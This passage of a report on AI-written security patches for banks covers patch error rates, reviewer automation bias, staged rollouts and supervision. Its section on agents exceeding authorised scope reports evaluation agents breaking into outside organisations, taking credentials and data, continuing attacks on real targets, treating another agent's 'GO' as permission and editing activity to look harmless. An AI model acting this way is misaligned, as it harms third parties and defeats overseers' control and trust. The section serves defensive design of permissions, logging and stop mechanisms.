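Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test of ten combinations of agent software and model on 63 crashes from the AI Cyber Challenge final. The agent software was current in February 2026. Each agent received the source code, the crash log and an input that caused the crash, and had three attempts. A patch passed if it compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash. Team members then read the patches and rejected any that introduced a new bug or unexpectedly changed what the program did.

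Between 20% and 40% of the passing patches were wrong, depending on the combination. The best combinations correctly patched about 45 of the 63 flaws, and about 80% of their passing patches were correct, so about 56 passed. The weakest correctly patched about 36, and about 60% of the passing patches were correct, so about 60 passed. The pass counts are estimates from rounded figures, and Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, but they suggest that a bank that chose a tool by how many of its patches pass could easily pick one of the weakest.

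The best results are clearly better than those from 2025. About 20% of passing patches from the best combinations were wrong, down from 38% for one of the simpler agents that Zhang and colleagues tried on the same flaws. Newer models may have lowered the share further.

Team Atlanta found 145 wrong patches and sorted them by type of mistake, with some counted under more than one. The most common mistake, found in 55 patches, was changing the program's normal behaviour. For example, several agents correctly added a check for a missing value but also made the function return early and skip the rest of its work. In 38 cases the patch treated a symptom, for instance by enlarging a block of memory when the fault was a miscounted length. In 28 cases the patch was in the right place but its check was too weak. The reviewers disagreed about four patches, so even experts can't always say whether a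 patch is correct.

Fewer patches pass manual review when the automatic checks are weaker. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) describes a manual review of 31 randomly chosen GPT-4o patches that stopped a crash in the core of the Linux operating system. Ten (32%) were plausibly correct, meaning they followed the same logic as the developers' own patch. Seven changed the right function without properly fixing the cause, and 14 were wrong. Stopping a crash is therefore weak evidence that a patch is correct. The 32% figure may not hold for current models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

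| Patches | Checks they had passed | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Zhang and colleagues) | Compiled, stopped the crash, passed project's tests | 33 of 53 (62%) |
| Best combinations of early 2026 (Team Atlanta) | Same | About 80% |
| Weakest combinations of early 2026 (Team Atlanta) | Same | About 60% |
| GPT-4o on the Linux kernel (*Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*) | Stopped the crash | 10 of 31 (32%) |

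Part of the gap may come from how developers train the models. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that a popular training method rewards models for results a program can score, so it expects them to do better on such tasks than on tasks that need human judgment. A program can score whether a patch passes a test suite, but not whether it preserves behaviour that no test covers.

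Tests can also be too strict. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (Gatti, 2026) compared five models and later found that five of the security tests had rejected valid patches that fixed the flaw in a different way. Correcting these tests raised each model's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points. A bank that writes its own tests should therefore have someone review samples of both rejected and accepted patches.

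### The 54% figure

Companies that sell patching tools have quoted a much higher error rate. *Xint’s Auto-Remediation Approach* (Leano, 2026) cites a study in which 54% of AI-written patches for complex flaws had serious faults, and says that Xint's own product does better because about 80% of its patches succeed.

The 54% figure comes from Off-by-1 Labs, a research unit of the password-manager company 1Password. According to its paper *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the lab had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. It excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the real patch. Of the remaining 6,080, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly and 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed the program's behaviour. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one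 or did both. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* gives a success rate of 47%, which seems to combine the first two groups.

This is a harsher test than most patches face. The researchers chose flaws whose full repair required changes in several files, functions or paths through the code. In some attempts, they also gave the models wrong information about the cause or the repair, as a developer might by mistake. The share of clean patches was 31% when all the information was correct and 15% when it was wrong. The 54% is also a share of all patches analysed, whereas Team Atlanta's 20–40% covers only those that had passed a set of tests.

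Some of the repairs counted as successful were fragile. In the Spring AI framework, an attacker could get a program to run commands hidden in ordinary text. A proper repair would replace the component that runs them with a restricted version. Both models often just neutralised certain characters in the text, which blocks the known attack but may not block a differently worded one. According to 1Password, 17% of all patches repaired the flaw robustly.

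The grading was unreliable. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, reports from the full paper that the two models graded the patches, including their own, and that their grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. The post accuses 1Password of publicising figures that its own researchers had already found to be wrong. The two grading errors it documents in most detail both made the patches look better than they were. In one, the graders used the Linux maintainers' first repair as the model answer, but that repair contained an off-by-one error. The same off-by-one error appeared in 248 of 783 patches, and the graders caught it in only 24. In the other, about 40% of the patches that used the right design for a Chrome flaw only moved the flaw elsewhere, and the graders passed many of them as clean.

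The study is therefore good evidence that these models struggled with difficult flaws, especially when someone had misinformed them, but 54% is not a reliable estimate for patches in general. 1Password has since acknowledged feedback that its settings and cost limits may have worsened the models' results.

Xint's 80% is a vendor's claim about its own initial tests. Leano doesn't say how many patches Xint tested, how difficult the flaws were or who judged the results, so the 80% can't fairly be compared with the 54%. He also says the unsuccessful patches introduced no new problems, which would be unusual because changed behaviour was the most common mistake in Team Atlanta's test. Xint confirms a repair by rerunning the original exploit, a check that the payment-only patch would pass even though it left the parser open to overlong refunds.

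### Faulty patches by people

People also write faulty patches. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined patches for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They called a patch *incomplete* if it did not fully remove the flaw and *regressive* if it introduced an error. They judged both by whether developers later had to make another change.

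To find such cases, they searched each project's history for later changes that mentioned the same CVE ID or the original patch. They set aside repairs that developers had finished within 24 hours, since these were probably single patches submitted in pieces. That left 440 vulnerabilities, or 14.2% of the total. They read a random sample of 50 and found that 26 had an incomplete patch and 17 a regressive one, with four in both groups. For all the vulnerabilities, this gives:

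incomplete: 14.2% × 26/50 ≈ 7%

regressive: 14.2% × 17/50 ≈ 5%

either: 14.2% × 39/50 ≈ 11%

Developers typically took half a year to complete an incomplete patch and about a month to fix a regressive one. Li and Paxson think their rates of faulty patches are underestimates, because they could find a faulty patch only if someone had noticed the fault and mentioned the original patch when correcting it.

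Other studies cover bugs of all kinds. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) estimated that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the repairs sampled in four large operating systems were incorrect and had affected users. The rate was 39% for repairs of bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations. Wu, who built a tool to detect bad patches, puts the rate at about 6% for the Linux kernel.

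The human 11% and the machines' 20% measure different things, so they don't show that people are about twice as reliable. The human patches had already become part of the software, in many cases presumably after a colleague had reviewed them. Reviewers would have rejected many of the machine patches at that point. The human rate also leaves out every fault that nobody has noticed, while Team Atlanta's members went looking for faults. The flaws being patched were different too. A fair comparison would give people and machines the same flaws and have reviewers judge the patches without knowing who wrote them.

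However, human and machine mistakes look similar. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) identifies three causes of incomplete patches by kernel developers. The crash symptoms misled some developers, some overlooked similar modules with the same flaw, and some introduced a new error afterwards. The payment-only patch is an example of the second cause. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists real cases in widely used Python software, including an incomplete repair to the PyYAML library that later let attackers run their own code. Reviewers who are good at catching human mistakes should therefore have some success with machine-written patches.

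### Looking for planted flaws

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes an online experiment that tested how well developers spot a planted flaw during code review. Participants reviewed a change that failed to check its input properly, the same broad kind of mistake as the parser's missing length check. The researchers told them only that the study was about ways to improve code review. The visible code contained everything needed to find the flaw and see how to exploit it. Afterwards, the researchers revealed that the study was about security and invited participants to look again.

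Developers often missed the flaw at first, although it was a common and easily detected type. Many of those who had missed it found it once they knew the change contained a vulnerability. So they could recognise it but had not been looking for it.

A follow-up experiment, *Less is More* (2022), tested reminders that a team could use in every review. Participants reviewed a code change containing two planted vulnerabilities. One group received only general instructions, while another was told that the researchers were interested in security issues. Two more groups got the same message with a checklist, and one group's checklist was tailored to the code. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), which summarises both experiments, concludes that asking reviewers to think about security can help them detect vulnerabilities. It mentions no additional benefit from the checklists.

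Reviewers of a security patch are already thinking about security, which should help, but the patch's description of one flaw may narrow their attention to that flaw. Someone who reads "this change stops overlong payment notes from crashing the parser" will probably check payments. It would be more useful to ask the reviewer to look for other ways to reach the same fault, such as through refunds.

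### Starting from a ready-made patch

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. The closest test of it for patches is a controlled trial by Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (*Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, 2024). They asked 40 student developers, with a median of six years' programming experience, to repair four bugs each in real Java projects. For each bug, a student got no suggestion, a correct patch, or a deceptive patch that passed all the project's tests but did not repair the bug. The students did not know which kind of patch they had or whether a person or a program had written it.

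When the suggested patch was correct, 93.3% of the students submitted a correct repair. When it was deceptive, 67.5% (27 of 40) submitted a repair that passed the tests but was wrong. Only 11 of the other 120 or so attempts produced such a repair.

The students rated the deceptive patches 6.05 out of 10 for quality on average, against 8.75 for the correct machine-written ones. One said the deceptive patch seemed to be "treating symptoms rather than disease". But suspicion was often not enough to make them reject the patch. In 30 of the 40 attempts with a deceptive patch, the student could not explain the underlying bug afterwards, and in 23 of those 30 the student submitted the patch anyway. Eladawy and colleagues found no evidence that more experienced students did better.

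The trial is an imperfect guide to the bank. The bugs were not security flaws, and the participants were students who didn't know the code and had a target of 30 minutes per bug. They were also trying to produce a repair, whereas a reviewer's job is to look for reasons to reject one. Nobody told them that a machine had written the suggestions, so the trial shows how people treat any ready-made answer. Knowing that a patch came from a respected tool might make them trust it more or less.

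Suggestions still helped overall. Eladawy and colleagues' statistical model implies that students without a suggestion produced a correct repair in roughly 37% of attempts. If four-fifths of the suggestions had been correct, about the share for the best combinations of early 2026, the success rate would have been at least 75%. Correct repairs would have doubled, but wrong ones might have too, because students without a suggestion often submitted nothing.

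Engineers who are responsible for the code may be stricter. Eladawy and colleagues mention that developers at Facebook judged only 48% of the patches from an internal tool, SapFix, to be correct, and altered half of those before using them. Professionals will therefore reject many machine-generated patches, but these figures don't show how many incorrect ones they accept. Knowledge of the code matters for human-written patches too. Yin and colleagues found that the people who wrote and reviewed incorrect fixes usually did not know enough about the code.

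AI tools often attach an explanation to the patch, as Xint's does, and a confident but mistaken explanation could mislead a reviewer. Wrong guidance misled the models in 1Password's study. According to flyingpenguin, the researchers thought developers would have a good chance of spotting the errors, but they had not tested this. Xint deliberately has no button to submit a patch automatically, so that engineers have to copy it into the code themselves and are more likely to read it. This is sensible, but an engineer can copy a patch without understanding it, as the students often did.

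### When patches arrive faster than people can read them

None of these experiments varied the number of changes a reviewer had to handle, but more changes leave less time for each. Zhang and colleagues spent two person-weeks reviewing 110 patches, or about 44 minutes each. At that pace, one reviewer could check about 11 patches in an eight-hour day. If 50 arrived every day, the reviewer would have less than ten minutes for each. The students spent an average of 23.5 minutes on the bugs that came with a deceptive patch, and most of them still submitted a wrong repair.

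Tim Jarrett of Veracode, which sells software for testing code, told CyberScoop that some automated review will be necessary, preferably by a different tool from the one that wrote the code. He suggested that, 90% of the time, the human reviewer might only need to see whether the automated review had approved the patch, which would free time for the other 10%. But the person would then add almost nothing to the review of most patches, and any fault the automated review missed would probably reach the bank's systems with a person's approval.

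### How many bad patches get through

The two rates combine by multiplication. If *p* is the share of patches that are wrong when they reach the reviewer, and *c* is the share of wrong patches that the reviewer catches, the share that is wrong and still gets approved is:

p × (1 − c)

Suppose 5 patches in 100 are bad and the reviewer catches half of them. Then 2.5 bad patches in every 100 pass review. If the bank installs 1,000 patches a year, about 25 of them will be faulty even though a reviewer signed off on them.

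Assuming that five in 100 patches are wrong is optimistic compared with the benchmark results, and assuming that reviewers catch half of those may be optimistic too. In the trial with students, 13 of 40 participants (32.5%) avoided submitting a wrong patch that passed the tests, although some of the 13 may have submitted nothing or something else that was wrong. The table uses catch rates of both 50% and 32.5%.

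| Bad patches per 100 | Still pass if the reviewer catches 50% | Still pass if the reviewer catches 32.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 20 (best combinations of early 2026) | 10 | 13.5 |
| 40 (weakest combinations of early 2026) | 20 | 27 |

In the middle row, a reviewer who catches half the bad patches and approves all the good ones will approve 90, of which 10 (11%) are bad. Li and Paxson's figures imply that at least the same share of human patches is faulty. If the human share is higher than that minimum, reviewed machine patches may already be about as good as human ones on flaws like those in the competition. This comparison depends on the guess that reviewers catch half the bad patches, so a bank would have to measure its own reviewers' rate. It could do this by occasionally slipping a patch with a known fault into the review queue, on a test copy of the code so that the patch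 can't be installed.

### What a signature assures, and what tests add

A reviewer's signature shows that a named person has accepted responsibility for the patch. If that person knows the payment system, the signature is also some assurance that the patch does what the bank wants, such as rejecting an overlong note rather than shortening it. But it is weak evidence that the flaw is gone, because a reviewer can easily read the payment-only patch, see that its check is right and approve it without thinking of refunds.

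An additional test reduces the number of bad patches that pass only if it catches faults the reviewer would miss. Suppose the reviewer catches half of the 5 bad patches, and a new test also catches half. If both catch the same ones, 2.5 still pass. If the test catches the ones the reviewer misses, none pass. If the two are unrelated, 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 pass. A second reviewer who reads the same description of the flaw is likely to make the same mistakes as the first. A test that sends random messages of every type to the parser doesn't rely on that description, so errors in it don't affect the test.

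1Password's graders lacked this independence and missed the kernel error nine times out of ten. They were the same models that had written the patches, and they worked from a reference answer that contained the error. According to flyingpenguin, the researchers found the error by mechanically comparing each rewritten function with the corrected repair, without using a grader. A bank patching a new flaw would have no corrected repair to compare with, so it would need tests from another source, ideally someone who has not seen the patch.

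*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) sets out a patch-evaluation sequence that a bank could adapt. Each patch must first stop the original crash, pass the developers' tests and withstand 12 hours of fuzzing that starts from the original proof of vulnerability. People review only the patches that survive, judging whether each one repairs the root cause. When two patches address the same flaw, they rate each separately before comparing them, so that a poor patch doesn't look good just because the other is worse.

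Twelve hours of fuzzing is far more than the five minutes that Shellphish's system allowed in the AI Cyber Challenge, and should find many of the incomplete patches. It will catch few of the patches that wrongly change a program's behaviour, the most common mistake in Team Atlanta's test, because a program that handles a valid payment wrongly may never crash. Reviewers' time is best spent looking for these mistakes. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (2025), a study of machine-written changes to open-source projects, gives some idea of which patches need the most review. New vulnerabilities were more likely in patches that touched more files or added more code, and when the original report did not explain how to reproduce the problem or what the program should have done.

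## Testing and patching live systems

Installing the shared patch can stop payments even if it has passed every test and a reviewer has approved it for good reasons. For example, one server might miss the update, or another program might rely on the old behaviour. An agent that reports only true findings can also do damage while searching a running system, because it may break into something the bank doesn't own. Better patches and more accurate findings do little to reduce either risk.

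### From approval to rollback

In this example, the bank runs the parser on 200 machines, which share the payment traffic equally. For *change approval*, an engineer writes down which machines will change, when, how staff will know that the change worked and how they can undo it. The change manager usually can't judge the code and relies on the earlier review for that, but may know that Friday evening is a bad time for a change because employers pay salaries then.

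The bank next installs the patch in a *test environment*, a copy of the payment system that handles no real money. There, staff can run differential tests of the old and new parsers on a day's recorded messages. The copy is never exact, though. If the recordings contain no messages from a foreign bank that formats its notes unusually, the test won't show how the patched parser handles them.

The patch then goes live in stages, perhaps on 2 machines, then 20, then 80 and finally all 200. The first machines to receive it are often called *canaries*, after the birds miners used to detect gas. A faulty patch would affect only about 1% of payments at the first stage.

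The wait between stages matters too, because a rare fault takes time to appear. If the patched parser mishandles a share *q* of payments, the chance that at least one of the next *n* payments triggers the fault is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A fault that affects 1 payment in 10,000 has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 5,000 payments and a 95% chance in 30,000. If the two canaries together handle 5,000 payments an hour, the bank should wait about six hours before patching more machines. The other 198 machines remain vulnerable during that time.

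The rollout continues only if the canaries pass *health checks*. Software compares their crashes, delays and share of messages refused with those of the unpatched machines over the same hours. A crash is easy to detect, but if the patch wrongly refuses notes of exactly 140 bytes, the only sign may be a small rise in refusals. A correct patch will also cause a rise if anyone is sending overlong notes, so someone who knows the payment system should decide in advance how large a rise will halt the rollout.

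Rolling back the canaries restores the vulnerability and doesn't send the payments that the patched machines rejected. The rollback may fail altogether if the new version has changed stored data in a way the old version can't read. The bank should rehearse the rollback in the test environment first.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows on its customers' machines. On 19 July 2024, one of its updates made more than 8 million Windows systems crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update contained only settings specifying which suspicious activity the software should look for, not program code. CrowdStrike released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

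CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this type of setting, which listed 21 fields, and the software, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier settings had accepted anything in the last field, so the software never needed a 21st value. One of the July settings required a particular value there, and the software crashed Windows when it read past the end of its list to check it. The bank's parser has a similar flaw, but it writes outside its memory instead of reading outside it.

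This type of setting had passed a stress test in March, and four earlier releases had worked. CrowdStrike had also run 12 automated test cases, but the test data allowed any value in the 21st field. The program that validated each new file was written on the mistaken assumption that the software would supply all 21 values.

A human approver would probably not have stopped the release. CrowdStrike says it relied on the March test, its trust in the validator and the earlier successes, and an approver would have had the same evidence. Only someone who compared the definition with the code would have had a reason to refuse.

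A staged rollout would very likely have caught the fault, because a machine crashed the next time Windows reported a certain routine activity. CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, starting with its own computers and then early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution covered the settings files, so even a bank with excellent change management could not apply it to them. CrowdStrike has since added canary tests, staged releases to successively larger groups with a waiting period after each, and more customer control over when these files arrive.

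Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those already crashing. The number of Windows machines running the software took ten days to return to about 99% of its earlier level.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unwanted trading, even though it had used a staged rollout. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

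On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing new code on its eight trading servers over several days, but a technician missed one of them. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. When orders carrying the signal arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth kept sending orders to the market after it had already bought or sold enough shares, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

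No problem appeared during the staged rollout, probably because the new code was for a stock-exchange programme that only began on 1 August. The servers had run for days without using the part that would fail. A bank could make the same mistake by testing its parser patch on two machines that never receive refunds.

The SEC thinks a written procedure requiring a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses. Even if a manager had correctly approved the new code beforehand, the technician could still have missed the server. Someone needed to check the servers after installation, or run a program that compared the files on all eight.

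Knight also missed warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the old function, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw an unusually large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the system that sent orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them.

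An attempted rollback made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and incoming orders then switched on the old function on those servers too. The old code had been safe only while no orders carried the signal. Before relying on a rollback, a bank therefore has to check that the old version still works with everything else that has changed.

### How health-care IT staff install patches

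Neither company was installing a security patch written by a machine. Field research better shows how organisations automate ordinary patching. For *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management*, Dissanayake, Jayatilaka and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 practitioners from three organisations that maintain health-care systems in Australia. Of 1,800 servers, staff typically patched 1,200 (67%) automatically and 400 (22%) by hand. They patched the other 200 (11%) semi-automatically, logging in to watch the installation and investigate problems.

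The organisations tested server patches in separate environments first. They lacked the resources to do this for desktop machines, so they usually installed patches on 10% of them, then another 30%, then the remaining 60%. If one team patched all 35,000 of its desktop machines this way, the first stage would include 3,500, which is a lot to repair if the patch is bad.

Staff often took over when conditions changed, such as when an emergency patch had to go out within 48 hours or an installation took longer than the outage the hospital had agreed to. They also stepped in when a patch could break another program on the same server, or when the supplier no longer supported an old system. Sometimes they had to persuade colleagues that patching was worth an interruption. One manager said no automation could handle a client who refused a restart because four "missions" were under way.

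Rollback was laborious. One interviewee recalled months when staff had to restore 20, 30 or 40 servers, sometimes by rebuilding the whole virtual machine. Staff often neglected verification because it took so much manual work, and another interviewee wanted better reports so that staff would not discover a problem a week later. These organisations therefore lacked the quick health checks and easy rollbacks that an automatic installer might depend on.

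An earlier study led by Dissanayake, *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022), measured how long such work takes. It examined the records of an Australian state health agency and the contractor that patched its servers. Of the 189 completed tasks that the researchers could classify as late or on time, 132 (70%) were late. Installation accounted for 54% of the delays, and testing and verification for 15% each.

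The most common cause of delay was coordination between people (24.9% of the recorded reasons), followed by waiting for someone to provide information or a decision (16.8%). One browser upgrade, planned for a week, took 11 months, partly because staff were waiting for approval of a price quote. Writing patches faster would not remove most of these delays. Removing a final signature might not help much either, because someone would still have to find a time when the hospital could do without the system.

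Both studies cover few organisations, apparently including the same state agency, and predate current agents. Some of the manual work they describe now looks easier to automate. For example, staff read long release notes to find which settings they had to change before installing a patch, and a language model could probably draft a list of those settings.

### Agents that went beyond their authorised scope

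Before a penetration test, the owner authorises a *scope*, which specifies the systems testers may touch and what they may do to them. In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that agents in their security evaluations had acted on outside systems without authorisation. The evaluators had removed or reduced some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to pass a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports unauthorised access to three organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs.

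| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Meant to be blocked | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards | Reduced | Misuse filters and usual monitoring off | Misuse filters off |
| Earliest reported unauthorised activity | May 2026 | April 2026 | 25 July 2026 |
| Organisation began stopping the tests | 19 July | 23 July | 28 July |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert led it to investigate. OpenAI linked the alert to the break-in the next day. One of its teams had already seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

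OpenAI had systems to monitor its models' reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

OpenAI's disclosure of a failure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and Anthropic found six in which models had reached real organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months and argued that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

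Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, while a newer internal model stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a task with no permitted solution.

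AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and ended all the runs within an hour. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so they were not independent failures. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

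A bank that used these models with their normal safeguards would probably face a much lower risk. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. But a bank may want some safeguards relaxed for its own tests, because models sometimes refuse legitimate security work.

Very hard tasks seem to increase the risk. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These unsolved tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. AISI found that errors in its instructions had made some tasks look impossible to complete within the intended scope. A bank could easily create a similar situation by asking an agent to break into a system with no findable flaw. The agent should be free to report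 that it found nothing, as Carlini and colleagues' agents were when they searched code.

### Limiting what agents can do

Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly listed which systems were in scope. Such a list takes little effort to write, but it relies on people to write it correctly and on the model to follow it. In its instructions, Anthropic incorrectly told the models that they had no internet access. A network rule that blocks outside connections works even if the instructions are wrong.

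The systems around the agent should therefore enforce *narrow permissions*. The agent that searches the bank's parser needs the code and a test machine, but no connection to live payments or the wider internet. Even small exceptions need testing. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal service that was supposed to give them only software packages. OpenAI has since added stronger isolation, and AISI now requires evaluators to justify any internet access.

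*Separate credentials* for each part of the process limit the damage if one part goes wrong. The bank could give the search agent permission to read code and run tests, and the patch-writing agent permission to propose changes. Only the installer could access live machines, and it would accept only approved patches for machines on a set list. The installer could be ordinary deployment software with no language model. A search agent that went beyond its task could not then install anything on the payment system.

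*Activity logs* allowed Anthropic to reconstruct events from months earlier. The bank should store its logs where agents can't change them, because in AISI's tests one agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. The bank should also monitor the logs. Evidence of Anthropic's first incident sat in its records from April, much as Knight's 97 emails sat in staff inboxes. Software can read every entry as it arrives and alert a person when an agent contacts an unapproved system.

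That person needs a *stop mechanism* that works and the authority to use it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It has also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Thirty minutes may be reasonable for a search in a sealed environment, but the whole Knight failure lasted only 45 minutes. Where losses build up that quickly, the bank needs a limit that stops the system automatically.

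Stopping an installation halfway can also leave machines running different versions, the kind of mismatch that started Knight's trouble. After pressing the stop button in a rehearsal, staff should therefore confirm that the agent's credentials no longer work, its connections have closed and every machine is running a known, safe version.

Finally, a person should *authorise the scope* of testing before an agent starts on a live system, and authorise any extension before the agent goes beyond that scope. The approval has to come through a channel that agents can't write to. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated because it recognised that its next step might be unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO", and the first treated this as permission.

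The person who signs must also have authority over the systems concerned. The bank can authorise an attack on its own test servers, but it can't consent for the payment library's maintainer or another bank. Scope decisions come up far less often than individual patches or commands, so the person making them should have time to find out who owns each system on the list.

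## Banks and their supervisors

A real bank has less freedom than the one in the example to decide who approves a patch. Laws and the card industry's standard require it to control changes to its software, and its supervisors can ask for the records. Since April 2026, when a few large banks gained access to Mythos Preview, those controls have also had to handle many more flaws.

### Why financial software is hard to patch

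Some banks keep their accounts and balances on core systems that are several decades old. *Arms Race* (2026), a report by the credit-rating company Moody's, calls this old technology the main weakness in banks' defences, partly because its complexity slows patching. An engineer who changes a payment parser may not know which old program reads its output, and whoever wrote that program may have retired. If the supplier no longer supports a system, there may be no patch, in which case the bank has to replace the system or shield it.

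Banks also share suppliers. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes long chains of commercial and open-source software that connect banks, payment systems and markets. A flaw in the parser's library would expose every bank that uses it. A bank that finds and reports the flaw protects its competitors too, but pays for the whole search itself. Aldasoro and colleagues think firms may therefore spend too little to find flaws, and recommend coordinated searches.

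Payments run day and night, so banks have few convenient times to restart their machines. A manager at the security company eSentire, quoted in ITPro's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, says patching often comes second to serving customers. The difficulty is real, though his company sells help with it. The example bank can patch two of its 200 machines while the other 198 carry the traffic, but a bank whose accounts all sit on one old mainframe may not be able to patch in stages.

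Finally, banks practise *separation of duties*, which means that whoever makes a change can't also approve it. This guards against fraud as well as mistakes, because a programmer who can install code alone could add a line that diverts payments. Agents make the separation harder to judge. If one agent writes a patch and another approves it, the log shows two names, but an engineer who writes the instructions for both agents controls both steps. To keep the duties separate, the bank would have to put a different team in charge of the approving system, with its own credentials and tests.

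### What large banks found with Mythos

JPMorgan Chase was a launch partner for Mythos Preview. Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley also had access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). In May, an anonymous source with knowledge of the findings told Reuters that the model was uncovering several hundred to thousands of vulnerabilities rated low to moderate. Banks were patching some of them in days when they might previously have waited weeks, and two anonymous sources thought banks might have to take systems offline more often. Reuters doesn't say whether the numbers are for one bank or several, or how many findings a person had confirmed, so readers can't calculate a true positive rate from them.

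Banks hurried to fix low-rated flaws because Mythos Preview was good at *chaining* them, that is, combining several into a serious attack. Suppose the bank rates its parser flaw as low because a filter discards overlong notes before they reach the parser. Another low-rated flaw lets a message skip the filter if its header contains an unusual value. An attacker who uses both flaws can send an overlong note straight to the parser.

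An analyst who reviews findings one at a time can easily miss such a combination. A list of 1,000 findings contains 499,500 pairs, before counting chains of three or more. The findings in most pairs are unrelated, but nobody could read every pair to find the exceptions. A model can search for chains, and people can then judge which ones lead to something important. Similarly, when the FCA, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, reviewed how firms use these models, several said they now give more weight to the disruption an attack path could cause than to the severity ratings of individual flaws.

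Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors in the second quarter of 2026 to fix vulnerabilities that AI models had found, adding to the 3,000 people it already had in that area, according to Cybernews' *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos*. The figures come from a television interview with the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, who didn't say how serious the flaws were. He warned that the people developing the AI software are trying to sell the bank their services.

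At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used for a security professional, 1,000 people working full time would cost about $31 million a quarter. It is unclear how many of the contractors check findings, write patches or test them, and therefore which stage needs the most people. But the hiring shows that, at least at first, automated discovery increased one large bank's demand for human labour.

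Firms in the FCA's review also said that even after experts had discounted a substantial proportion of the models' findings, the genuine ones could strain the teams that repair and install software. Open-source maintainers have a similar backlog, but a bank can hire more staff to clear some of its own.

Smaller banks have fewer options. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, five times as much as Anthropic's best widely available model at the time. One of Reuters' sources said smaller banks also lacked the computing power to use it. Larger banks were passing on some of what they learned, which helps with shared software but not with flaws in a small bank's own code.

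### How long banks take to fix a flaw

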